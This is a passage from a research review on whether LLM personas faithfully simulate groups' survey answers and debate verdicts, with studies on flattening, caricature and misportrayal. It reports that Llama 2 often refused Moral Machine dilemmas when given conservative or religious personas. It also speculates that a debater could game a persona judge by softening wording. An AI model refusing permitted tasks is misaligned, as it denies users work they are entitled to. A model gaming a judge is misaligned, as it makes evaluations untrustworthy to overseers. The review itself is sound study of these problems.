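Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the United States. But Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used the European Social Survey to test personas from 30 countries on 42 questions. Wang sampled 685 respondents per country, described each in up to 20 facts and had two small open models answer for them. For each question, Wang then correlated the 30 simulated national averages with the real ones.

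When the personas had only an age, a birth year and a gender, the median correlation for the better model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was −0.03. Adding the country name raised it to 0.52, and the country name alone also gave 0.52. The full profile gave 0.44, and information about income and politics tended to make the ranking of countries worse. The model evidently relied on a general picture of what people in each country think, and details about the person did not make that picture more accurate.

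The correlation doesn't show whether that idea is a stereotype or knowledge of real surveys, and the idea was not very precise. Averaging the real answers from a country's neighbours ranked countries about as well as the model did, and came closer to the country's actual average on 41 of the 42 questions. This method only works if someone has surveyed the neighbours. Otherwise, a persona may be the only estimate available, but nobody can check it.

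Within countries, the personas barely predicted individuals' opinions. The median correlation between personas and the people they were based on was at most 0.028, while a regression on five demographic traits reached 0.210. Wang also ran the same personas twice and found that 95% of the variation among personas from the same country was random variation between runs, so their profiles explained very little of it.

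A close match to a country's average opinions did not predict a close match to its individuals' opinions. Switzerland had one of the better matches between simulated and real averages (a correlation of 0.91 across questions) but one of the worse matches for individuals (0.014). Israel had a weaker match on averages (0.75) and the best match for individuals, though that was only 0.077.

Wang's models have seven and eight billion parameters and date from 2024, so larger ones may use the details of a profile better. But Chen and colleagues tested much stronger models and still found no advantage over demographic baselines, which suggests that increasing model size is not enough by itself.

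Wang found a correlation of 0.82 when pooling all questions and countries, nearly twice the median for individual questions. The pooled figure is misleading because the questions used scales of different lengths, and a model earns a high correlation just by giving bigger numbers on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one.

The direction of the scale also matters. On whether same-sex couples should have the right to adopt, the correlation was −0.73, so the model ranked the countries almost backwards. On this question low numbers meant agreement, but the prompt gave only a range of numbers without explaining which end was which. Once Wang named the ends of the scale in words, adding the country name improved the ranking on most of these reversed questions too. A persona judge that has to score a debate from 1 to 10 could make the same mistake, so it seems safer to ask for the verdict in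 words.

### Where personas do best

Personas come closest to real opinion on questions that pollsters ask often. The simulated population that Morris and colleagues tested was 2.1 points off a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points off on which party people would support for Congress, but as much as 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Approval of a president is also a partisan question, so a persona that includes a party already gives the model most of the answer. And because the results of such polls are published constantly, a model may have learned those results without learning how a group thinks.

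Wang's results fit this explanation. Across countries, correlations were near 0.80 for trust in the police, parliament and the courts, but the models did badly on people's health, income and sense of safety. Wang suggests that models can reproduce what others publicly say about a country better than what its residents report about themselves. This is plausible, but the reversed scales account for much of the difference, and the experiment did not test the idea directly.

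In the digital-twin study, the twins did worse on political questions than on social or personality questions. This may not contradict the findings above, because Peng and colleagues were comparing individuals, on studies that included new and unpublished material. A model can predict that 45% of the public approves of something, and roughly how the parties divide, without being able to predict which members of a party dissent.

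The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The devout student is outside the last of these groups, and many people a designer would add to widen a panel's range of views would be outside at least one.

A debate can also move from a familiar question to an unfamiliar one. Pollsters have often asked whether the law should allow assisted dying, but they have probably seldom asked whether a review by two doctors would protect a patient from family pressure, which is what the debaters in the example argue about. A persona that performs well on the general question could therefore be guessing by the second round of the debate.

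### A survey answer comes before the arguments

All these comparisons use answers that people gave without hearing a debate. A judge's verdict depends on more than that. Let *s* be the share of a group that supports the law before the debate, *k* the share of those supporters who keep their view, and *c* the share of opponents who change their minds. Support after the debate is then

$$s' = sk + (1-s)c.$$

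Suppose 60% of nurses support the law at first, and after the debate 95% of them still do, while 30% of the opponents now support it too. Support rises to 69%. Personas that matched the survey perfectly but never changed their minds would stay at 60%. Personas that matched it equally well but were too easily persuaded, so that 80% of opponents switched, would reach 89%. A survey can verify initial support (*s*), but not the share of supporters who keep their view (*k*) or the share of opponents who switch (*c*). In the COVID-19 debates, people changed their first answer about a quarter of the time, so the changes that a survey misses can be substantial.

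Survey experiments come somewhat closer to debate judging, because researchers give different groups of people different texts and compare their answers. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 could predict the effects in 70 such experiments on representative American samples. This is the best evidence that models can predict something about how people respond to what they read. Evidence on digital twins is less favourable. Peng and colleagues report that in an earlier test, twins from the same dataset reproduced only about half of the experimental effects researchers looked for.

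Measuring how a short text affects the public on average also doesn't show how a particular group would respond to three rounds of argument with a reply to every point. To estimate *k* and *c* for nurses, a researcher has to record real nurses' verdicts before and after a debate. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both recorded people's answers before and after, but on factual claims, where people who change their minds may be correcting a mistake.

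## Moral and political judgments made in persona

Several studies give personas tasks that are closer to judging than answering a survey is, such as deciding who is to blame for a quarrel or whether a comment is offensive. Many of them report that the persona changed the verdict, but this does not by itself show that the persona changed it in the way real members of the group it represents would.

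### A changed verdict and a faithful one

Suppose 60% of the public would support the assisted-dying law after a debate, and 65% of nurses would. If a default judge supports the law in 60% of runs and the nurse persona supports it in 90%, the persona has moved the verdict in the right direction, but six times too far. Let *d* be the default judge's support, *p* the persona's, *H* the public's and *G* the group's. A persona changes the verdict if *p* differs from *d*. The change is faithful if

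$$p - d \approx G - H.$$

A persona can change the judge's verdict by the right amount and still leave it wrong. If the default judge starts at 80%, adding the correct 5 points for nurses gives 85%, far from the real nurses' 65%. A persona that fell to 65% would match the nurses exactly, even though it had moved in the wrong direction. A panel needs verdicts that match those of real nurses, but a correct change is better evidence that the model knows how nurses differ from other people.

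Checking either one requires human verdicts sorted by group, which most studies lack. It also requires repeated runs, because a gap between the nurse and the student means little if two runs of the nurse differ by as much. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measures separately how much one persona's answers to a moral questionnaire vary between runs and how much answers vary between personas.

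### Whom a self-driving car should spare

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save when it could not save everyone. Many participants also gave their age, politics, religion and other details, so researchers can compare a model's choices under a persona with those of the people the persona describes. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 10,000 such dilemmas, using seven pairs of opposing personas. Each persona was a short phrase, such as "a conservative person" or "a progressive person".

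They measured nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old. A value of 0.3 on that one would mean sparing the young 30 percentage points more often. If *a* and *b* are the preferences of two opposing personas, the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (a_i - b_i)^2}.$$

For GPT-4o, the distance between the conservative and progressive personas was 0.48, the same as if they had agreed on eight preferences and differed by 48 points on the ninth. Much of this gap came from social status. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, while the progressive persona favoured those of lower status, which reversed the model's default preference. Real conservatives and progressives gave similar answers, and age and gender divided people more than politics did. None of the human groups reversed any of the nine preferences.

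The political personas also matched their groups poorly. Without a persona, GPT-4o's distance from all participants was 0.85. The conservative persona's distance from real conservatives was 0.90, and the progressive persona's distance from real progressives was 1.16. The baseline is imperfect because it uses everyone's answers, but the two political groups answered so similarly that this probably matters little.

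Without a persona, GPT-3.5 was further from people, at a distance of 1.02, and 13 of its 14 personas were closer than that to their groups. In almost every opposing pair, both personas improved on that distance, which suggests that having any persona helped GPT-3.5.

Llama 2 gave a clear answer to 93% of the dilemmas without a persona, but often refused to choose with one, answering clearly only 7% of the time as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person. These models are old and newer ones may refuse less, but anyone running a panel should report refusals by persona. Otherwise the panel could lose its religious and conservative members without anyone noticing.

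### Who is to blame in a quarrel

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used dilemmas closer to ordinary life, taking 131 relationship disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and keeping only cases that had divided human readers. The 500 personas combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Four models rated each dispute from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are).

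Ideology and personality had the strongest effects on these opening ratings. Left-libertarian personas blamed the narrator least and right-authoritarian ones most. Open and agreeable personas were more lenient, conscientious ones were harsher, and social class made no significant difference.

GPT-4o judged the narrator more harshly when given any persona. It averaged 2.86 without one, and every group of personas scored lower. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 became more lenient instead. GPT-4o's judgments also depended on its role in the dispute. Across 100 personas, it averaged 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator and 1.82 when told to imagine being the opponent. Making the nurse persona a party to the case, for example by saying the patient is her own, might therefore change the verdict more than her profession does.

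The researchers then paired personas that disagreed and had them argue for up to five turns each, stopping early if their ratings converged. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, as did personas high in openness or agreeableness. The paper treats frequent agreement as a sign of persuasive success, but some of these personas agreed by yielding. When a debate ended in agreement, personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to have kept their original answer.

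These personas belong to the debaters, who also rate their own stances, and there is no separate judge. A debater who has just written several arguments for a position may be slower to abandon it than a judge who has only read them, so the shifts in their ratings are weak evidence of how a persona judge would respond.

Liu and colleagues could not compare the personas with the human groups they represent, because the Reddit data does not record who the human readers were. They instead compare their results with findings from psychology, such as conservatives' greater concern for authority and loyalty. These findings can support the direction of an effect but not its size. The models' training data probably also includes these findings, so the models could be repeating what psychologists wrote about conservatives.

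A persona's position can also shift during a debate. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) had partisan personas discuss political issues. When the model's default answer leaned to one side, the persona on the other side tended to drift towards that answer, even when every agent in the debate had a partisan persona. In *Simulating Ethics* (2025), two panels of six personas debated how to allocate scarce ventilators. An intensive-care nurse and a consequentialist sat on both panels, but some of the other members differed. On the first panel, both voted to let doctors withdraw a ventilator as a patient's prognosis changed, while nobody on the second panel voted for that policy. Each debate was run only once, so the difference may be due to chance, but the two personas' descriptions evidently did not determine their votes.

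### Rating offensive comments

Datasets of offensive or impolite text allow a better test, because some record who gave each rating. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), an early large study, had 17 models label texts as a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would. In extreme cases, this changed more than 80% of a model's labels. But when InstructGPT, one of the two best models, was given a rater's profile, its accuracy at predicting that person's toxicity ratings rose only from 43% to 44%. Models whose labels changed more did not gain more accuracy.

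Five of the seven datasets contained no profiles of their annotators, so Beck and colleagues used profiles of another dataset's annotators. Accuracy still improved on some of the five. Those gains can hardly have come from information about the five datasets' own annotators, so higher accuracy alone does not show that a persona represents anyone.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) provides the clearest test of faithful change. The researchers had 23 open models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, with and without a demographic persona. They compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. The table gives the offensiveness results on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column shows how far each group's average rating was from the overall average, and the last shows how far the persona moved the ratings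 of models trained as assistants.

| Group | Real difference | Shift from persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The Black persona moved ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as everyone else did, so an accurate female persona would not have changed the ratings, yet the models gave higher offensiveness ratings when playing a woman.

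Occhipinti and colleagues also measured how well each persona's distribution of ratings matched its group's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On offensiveness, adding the persona reduced the match by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for women, and 0.087 for Black women, the largest loss. Averaged over the three tasks, the persona slightly improved the match for White raters and for men. The models already matched White raters best without a persona, so on average the personas widened the gap between White raters and a group the models matched less well.

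A persona can bring a judge's politeness ratings closer to a group's without capturing how that group differs from others. Default judges rated emails 0.38 for politeness on average and people rated them 0.58, so almost any increase improved the match. Most personas raised the ratings, but only 5 of the 11 shifted them in the direction in which their group differed from everyone else. Asian raters, for example, scored emails 0.027 below the average, while the Asian persona raised the models' ratings by 0.029.

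In base models, which have no assistant training, personas improved the match with every group on average over the three tasks. Assistant training may therefore cause some of the problem. A larger assistant did not use personas better than a smaller one. The models gave their ratings without reasoning first, so a judge that reasons about a transcript might behave differently.

### Political personas and hostile posts

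Political personas barely changed how accurately models identified hate speech in general posts in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), although party and ideology had mattered more than demographic details in survey profiles. The study gave a political questionnaire to models playing 200,000 invented personas, then had the personas with the most extreme answers judge the posts. On 10,000 general posts, Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy was 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one.

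The personas differed more on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. With Llama 3.1 70B, left-wing personas flagged 70% of the posts attacking liberals, while right-wing personas flagged 51%. For posts attacking right-wingers, the figures were 63% and 76%. With Qwen2.5 32B, personas were also more likely to flag attacks on their own side. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing personas flagged more posts regardless of the target.

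The dataset labels all 688 posts as hateful, so each side missed more of the hate aimed at its opponents. This difference had not shown up in overall accuracy on general posts. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found no link between a persona's politics and its decisions about hateful memes. A designer who tests a panel only on uncontroversial material could likewise conclude that the personas make no difference.

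Real partisans may also protect their own side, but Civelli and colleagues did not ask any to rate the posts, so it is unclear whether the personas did this more than real partisans would. Judges without personas may be less partisan than people are. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four political experiments and found that models without personas did not reproduce the way people's loyalties affect their reasoning. Adding a persona could supply the missing partisanship or introduce too much.

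The same doubt applies to *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), in which partisan personas made models' endorsement of persuasive posts and news more polarised. It also applies to *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), in which Republican personas were less accurate than Democratic ones at judging misinformation in every model except Qwen 2.5. *Persuasion at Play* (2025) did compare demographic personas with people on misinformation, and found a correlation of 0.41 between their judgments of individual items. But the items were factual claims, so a persona and a person could agree because both judged them correctly.

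### Responding to a persuasive text

A debate judge also has to respond to how someone argues. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested whether personas and people respond alike to changes in a text's wording. In the study, 179 Republicans saw ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, some in their original form and others in which a model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. Six OpenAI models did the same task, playing personas with the same demographics.

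The milder words did not change people's trust in the headlines, their sense that they were getting the whole story, or their willingness to consider the view, but personas from all six models responded as though the change had worked. A second experiment reframed the issue itself, which made conservatives more receptive. The personas mostly moved in the same direction, but sometimes too far. Three of the models also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly, and all six wrongly predicted that reframing would work best on people who identified strongly with their political side.

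The first experiment is more worrying for debate, because a debater trained against a judge with a conservative persona could learn to win more often by softening its adjectives, without becoming more convincing to real conservatives.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) comes closer to the judge's task. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that changed the poster's mind and one that didn't. They had eight models read the original post, take the role of its author and judge whether each reply had changed their view. The models had no demographic details, but they did have the poster's own reasons, which a short persona usually leaves out.

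The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e},$$

where *a* is the share of cases in which model and person agree and *e* is the share expected by chance. Half of the replies had succeeded, so *e* is 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with people in 59% of cases, a kappa of 0.178, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, in 54%, a kappa of 0.079. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since another person would also struggle to say which reply changed a stranger's mind. But the models agreed with one another much more than with people, which points to a shared way of judging that differs from the human one.

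People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while models preferred replies that used the same vocabulary as the original post. Models also gave more weight than people did to credentials and personal experience, and less to purely emotional appeals, although only about 1% of replies relied on emotion alone. Models agreed with people no more or less on questions of value than on questions of fact.

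All eight models became harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to predict the author's reaction rather than play the author. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly reported a change of mind in 38% of all cases when playing the author, but in only 9% when predicting. The prompt for a persona judge also has to ask the model either to play the persona or to predict its reaction, and that choice could determine whether the nurse changes her mind about the law.

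### Who argued better

Many debate prompts ask which side argued better, and adopting a faithful persona may barely change the answer. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), people's rankings of persuasiveness were nearly the same across political, age and gender groups. Groups with matching overall rankings can still disagree about individual debates, but if a conservative and a progressive persona regularly disagree about who argued better, they are probably exaggerating a difference between the groups.

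Human ratings can also contradict what a theory predicts about a group. Moral foundations theory holds that conservatives care more than liberals about loyalty, authority and purity, and the conservative personas in Liu and colleagues' experiment followed it. *The Moral Debater* (2022) had real liberals and conservatives rank computer-written arguments that appealed to different values. The conservatives gave half of their first places to arguments about care and fairness and only a quarter to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, so a persona that followed the theory would have misjudged them.

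### Full debates on value questions

No published study appears to have compared the verdicts of persona judges with those of members of the groups they represent on the same full debates about moral or political questions. The evidence on whether personas make a model judge as the group would comes from short texts, and much of it is unfavourable. The evidence from full debates shows only that personas can change verdicts, and the main experiments on that used factual claims.

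*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on real political arguments from 5,376 debates on Debate.org, and also ran nearly 150,000 controlled conversations. The models were more receptive to left-leaning speakers than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, a left-leaning speaker might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning speaker because the state is overreaching. The political profiles in this study belonged to the speakers, and the models had no persona. The results suggest that a model judge may favor left-leaning speakers by default, which a conservative persona would have to correct before it could match real conservatives' judgments.

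Cost is one reason for the gap. A researcher would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, such as 65% support among nurses and 60% among the public, at the usual 5% significance level. The experiments on factual debates described earlier had 68 and 92 human judges. Detecting a 30-point difference would take only about 40 people per group, so the first tests could use groups that disagree sharply, such as devout students and the general public on assisted dying.

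## How personas flatten and caricature groups

The nurse persona supports the assisted-dying law in 90% of runs, but only 65% of real nurses would. This caricatures nurses by exaggerating how far they differ from the public, and flattens them by hiding most of those who would oppose the law. A panel can make both mistakes and still show about as much overall disagreement as the public does, so detecting them requires measuring disagreement within groups separately from differences between groups.

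### Splitting the disagreement in two

Score a verdict for the law as 1 and a verdict against it as 0. If group *g* makes up a share *w* of the public and supports the law at rate *p*, and overall support is *p̄*, then

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,p_g(1-p_g)}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,(p_g-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

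The total is 0.25 when the public divides evenly and 0 when everyone agrees. Answers on a scale can be analyzed the same way. The within-group part is then the average variance inside each group, and the between-group part is the variance of the group averages.

Suppose the public consists of three equally large groups, and each persona always gives its group's majority answer.

| | Real groups | Personas |
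|---|---|---|
| Pensioners' support | 55% | 100% |
| Nurses' support | 60% | 100% |
| Students' support | 45% | 0% |
| Overall support | 53% | 67% |
| Variance within groups | 0.245 | 0 |
| Variance between groups | 0.004 | 0.222 |
| Total variance | 0.249 | 0.222 |

Among the public, 98% of the disagreement is within groups, but the personas disagree only between groups. Someone reading the panel's verdicts would conclude that students oppose the law and nurses support it, when each group is close to evenly split. A researcher who checked only total variance would miss this, because it is nearly the same for the panel and the public.

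Flattening and caricature are hard to separate on a yes-or-no verdict, because a group whose members all agree must be at 0% or 100%. The more visible error depends on where the majorities lie. If 52% of students supported the law instead of 45%, all three groups of personas would support it unanimously, and the panel would show no differences between groups. On a ten-point scale, by contrast, every nurse persona could give the real nurses' average answer, which would flatten the group without caricaturing it.

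This formula does not account for misportrayal. A panel could get every percentage right even if its personas of devout students gave the reasons that outsiders imagine such students have.

### How much disagreement disappears

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, measured the loss of spread in answers from a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They took 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and described each one to the model using 14 demographic facts. For each person, the model answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times.

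The personas' average answers were moderately close to the real ones, missing by about 0.4 of a human standard deviation. But the standard deviation of their answers was only 24% of the human one when the model received the questions in small batches, and 23% when it received them all at once. On a given question, a standard deviation 24% as large as the human one means about 6% of the variance.

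One question asked how justifiable euthanasia is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). People averaged 4.06, with a standard deviation of 3.17. Personas given all the questions at once had nearly the same average, 4.10, but a standard deviation of only 1.05. Few of them therefore held firm views on either side, and those are the views most important to represent in a debate about assisted dying.

These figures cover the whole sample, but they also limit the personas' disagreement within groups, because variance within groups cannot exceed total variance. On euthanasia, the personas' total variance was at most 14% of the human total. Even if the 14 demographic facts explained half of the variance among people, which would be unusually high, the personas would still lack more than two thirds of the disagreement found within human groups.

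The personas all gave the same answer on each of eight questions. Seven of these were about serious wrongs such as theft, bribery, terrorism and claiming benefits dishonestly. People disagreed considerably about claiming benefits dishonestly, with an average of 2.51 and a standard deviation of 2.20, while every persona answered 1. Some of the human spread on such questions must come from carelessness or from misreading the scale, so a perfect simulation of opinion should probably vary a little less than the survey does, but it should not vary this much less.

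Homosexuality was the main exception. The standard deviation of the personas' answers on it was about two thirds that of the human answers. Lam and colleagues think the model identified it as a contested moral issue in Singapore. If so, a designer who tests a panel on a famous controversy will overestimate how much its personas disagree on other subjects.

Basing personas on detailed records of individuals reduces flattening but does not remove it. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built from people's answers to 500 questions varied less than the people did on 154 of 164 outcomes. The difference was statistically significant on 146 of those 154. In the Pew comparison with real polls, Smith and colleagues found that synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal.

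Personas can also leave out undecided people. When Morris and colleagues asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could build more homes, their personas almost never answered "Don't Know". A debate panel without undecided members lacks the people who are probably most likely to be persuaded by arguments.

Flattening could also distort how much a debate seems to change opinion. Suppose 40% of nurses support the law beforehand and an argument would raise that to 52%. If every nurse persona gives the majority answer, support among the personas jumps from 0% to 100%. If an argument instead raised real support from 20% to 45%, support among the personas would stay at 0%.

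### Exaggerated groups

If each persona gave its group's majority answer, this would produce both near-unanimous answers and the exaggerated differences between groups that the Pew researchers found. The simulated public would look unanimous when most members of every group give the same answer, but a small gap between groups would become a large one when their majorities differ. Pew's results do not prove that this is what happens, but the zoning question had a similar pattern, with the model exaggerating support on both sides and also putting the wrong side in the lead.

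Caricature can also show in what a persona writes. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a way to detect it without human data, using two measures. Individuation is how easily a classifier can distinguish a persona's text from text by an unspecified person on the same topic. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the persona has had no effect. Exaggeration is how far the text reflects the persona's defining features rather than the topic. The method places each answer on a scale between words typical of the persona with no particular topic and words typical of the topic with no particular persona.

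Text that scores high on both measures is likely to be a caricature. A devout student persona that discussed whether two doctors could detect coercion would score low on exaggeration, while one that filled its answer with references to prayer and family honour would score high. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalised groups were especially prone to caricature, as were its simulations on general, uncontroversial topics. A model with little to say about a topic may fall back on the persona. Debate topics are usually specific and contested, which should reduce caricature.

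CoMPosT compares a model's text only with other text from the same model, so it can show that a persona talks a lot about its identity, but not that real members of the group talk about it less.

*A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with responses written by people, focusing on race. The models emphasized racial markers, overused culturally coded language and wrote elaborate sentences that told reductive stories. The paper lists benevolent bias, or flattering stereotypes, among the harms. A designer who looks only for insults would miss a nurse persona who is always selfless, although real nurses might find her as false as an insulting one.

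### When the profile decides too much

Real people who share a profile still disagree. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested whether personas that share a profile do too. They drew 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey, 14,000 in all, and described each person by 31 facts from the survey: country, nine facts about circumstances such as age and health, and 21 answers about personal values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person.

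The researchers used the same regression to predict the real answers and the simulated ones from the 31 facts. If *R*² is the share of a source's variance that the regression predicts, then the variation due to the profile, in units of human variance, is

$$\text{explained} = R^2 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{simulated answers})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{human answers})}.$$

This is the same split as before, with profiles in place of groups. Averaged over the 15 questions, the results were as follows.

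| Source | Explained by profile | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The total variation in Gemini's answers was not far below that in people's answers, but Gemini's answers depended on the profile about three times as much, and the variation that the profile didn't explain was less than a third of the human amount. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. They still found it when they assumed that half of the variation in people's answers was measurement error.

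The same models can caricature groups on one question and flatten the differences between people on another. On whether children should learn obedience above all, the models' answers varied more between profiles than people's answers varied in total (1.22 for both models, compared with 0.228 for the profile's effect on people). On interest in politics, the models' answers varied less than people's. "Quite interested" made up 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 33% of people's. A fifth of people said they were not interested at all, compared with only 0.1% of the simulated answers.

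The models also gave most weight to whichever fact about a person was closest in meaning to the question, rather than to the facts that best predict people's answers. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, how much the person valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. It accounted for only 14% in people's answers, where the country they lived in mattered more. Similarly, how much the person valued nature dominated the models' answers about climate change.

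A persona judge could easily do the same. If the nurse is described as valuing personal choice, the judge may base its decision almost entirely on that detail, although real nurses who value choice would still disagree over safeguards, cost and what they have seen at work. The experiment probably strengthened the effect by always listing the values last in the prompt, immediately before the question. Suchecki and Florès acknowledge that they did not vary the order. The prompt also told the model to play "a consumer", an odd role for questions about religion and immigration.

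Over-determination can look like success when simulated answers are compared with the average answer for a profile. The simulated answers correlated with the estimated average at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers, so the personas were more typical of their profiles than the people were. The simulated answers correlated less well with those of the particular person each persona copied, at 0.28 and 0.26.

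The personas' answers were also simpler than people's. Suchecki and Florès estimated how many independent patterns the answers to 15 questions contained, using a measure that would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. People scored 9.67, Gemini's personas 5.03 and GPT-5-mini's 5.31. A few answers therefore make it easier to predict a persona's other views than a person's.

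### The group as outsiders see it

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) studied both flattening and misportrayal in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They ran a series of studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities and four models. They used two human standards for each group, the answers of its members and the answers of outsiders asked to respond as a member would.

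For some groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of members than to members' own answers. Comparing the personas only with members would have revealed an error but not its source. Including the imitations shows that the models were wrong in the way outsiders are. The models' answers also varied less than those of real members.

The paper's third concern is that identity prompts essentialise groups, meaning that they treat an identity as a fixed essence that explains what its members think. Telling a judge to decide "as a Muslim" implies that being Muslim is what matters to the verdict, even if the debate is about parking charges. Two experiments give this concern some numerical support. Suchecki and Florès found that profiles determined simulated answers far more than they determined real ones. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models changed their offensiveness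 ratings when playing women, although real women rated the texts almost exactly as everyone else did.

Misportrayal may be the worst of the three errors for a panel that reports reasons along with verdicts. A reader can correct a wrong percentage by looking at a real poll. But if the student persona explains its verdict by citing a cleric's ruling, when real students would have talked about life as a trust from God, the reader learns something false about why people disagree. Members of the group have to check the explanations, because outsiders may find the false version convincing.

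### What might cause these errors

#### Text by outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute misportrayal to the way training text records identity. People rarely state their demographics when they write online, so a phrase such as "a blind man" often appears in text written about blind people rather than by them. Prompting a model with that phrase then produces an outsider's view.

The comparison with outsiders' imitations supports this explanation, and so does the finding by Lutz and colleagues that names and interview formats produce fewer stereotypes than explicit labels. Neither is a direct test, which would require training similar models on text with and without reliable information about who wrote it.

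#### Favouring the likeliest answer

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also argue that training rewards likely answers, which would explain flattening. This needs some care, because predicting text does not by itself reward a model for ignoring minorities. Suppose 60% of nurses in the training data support the law. If a model gives support a probability of *q*, its average penalty in training is

$$-0.6\log_2 q - 0.4\log_2(1-q).$$

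The penalty is lowest, at 0.97, when *q* is 0.6, and rises to 1.77 if the model gives support a probability of 95%. In principle, this stage of training therefore teaches a model the real proportions. Flattening occurs if a later step turns a 60% probability into a near-certain answer, either because the researcher always takes the most likely output or because further training has shifted more probability onto it.

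That would explain the model that described a 70–30 split correctly but gave the same answer 200 times. It had information about the minority but didn't use it when answering. On less familiar questions, a model may not have the information.

#### Tuning for agreeable answers

The best tested of the proposed causes is that the people whose ratings shape assistant training tend to prefer polite, moderate and socially acceptable answers. Kirk and colleagues (2024), cited by Suchecki and Florès, found that training on human feedback significantly reduced the diversity of models' output compared with training on example answers alone. Sorensen and colleagues found that most models' answers moved further from the public's after assistant training.

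Neither result is a measure of disagreement within simulated groups, and Suchecki and Florès say that such evidence does not establish what narrowed the answers in their own experiment, which tested only finished assistants. A direct test would give the same personas to a model before and after each stage of training and split the variance in its answers each time.

The pattern of errors suggests that this tuning plays some role. Peng and colleagues found that their twins tracked people less well on questions with a socially desirable answer, and seemed more likely to give that answer. In Singapore, most of the questions on which personas' answers never varied were about acts that a polite assistant would be expected to condemn.

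#### The model's own leanings

Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of a twin's answer as a mixture of the person's answer and what the model would have said anyway. Their twins trusted other people more than the real participants did, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found online advertising less intrusive. According to a later abstract of the study, reposted by The Living Library, the twins' answers were only modestly more accurate than those the model gave without any information about the person.

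The European experiment partly tests this, because it gave two models the same 14,000 profiles. On average, their answers differed from the human mean by 0.44 and 0.50 standard deviations. Both models portrayed people as less religious, less keen on obedience and more interested in politics than they were. But Gemini portrayed them as less trusting of others (by 0.56 standard deviations), while GPT-5-mini portrayed them as more trusting (by 0.49). Because the profiles were identical, that difference must come from the models or their settings.

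A pull towards the model's default can explain flattening but not caricature. If every answer moves a fraction *s* of the way towards the same default, all differences between people shrink in proportion, and both parts of the variance become

$$(1-s)^2 \times \text{the original variance}.$$

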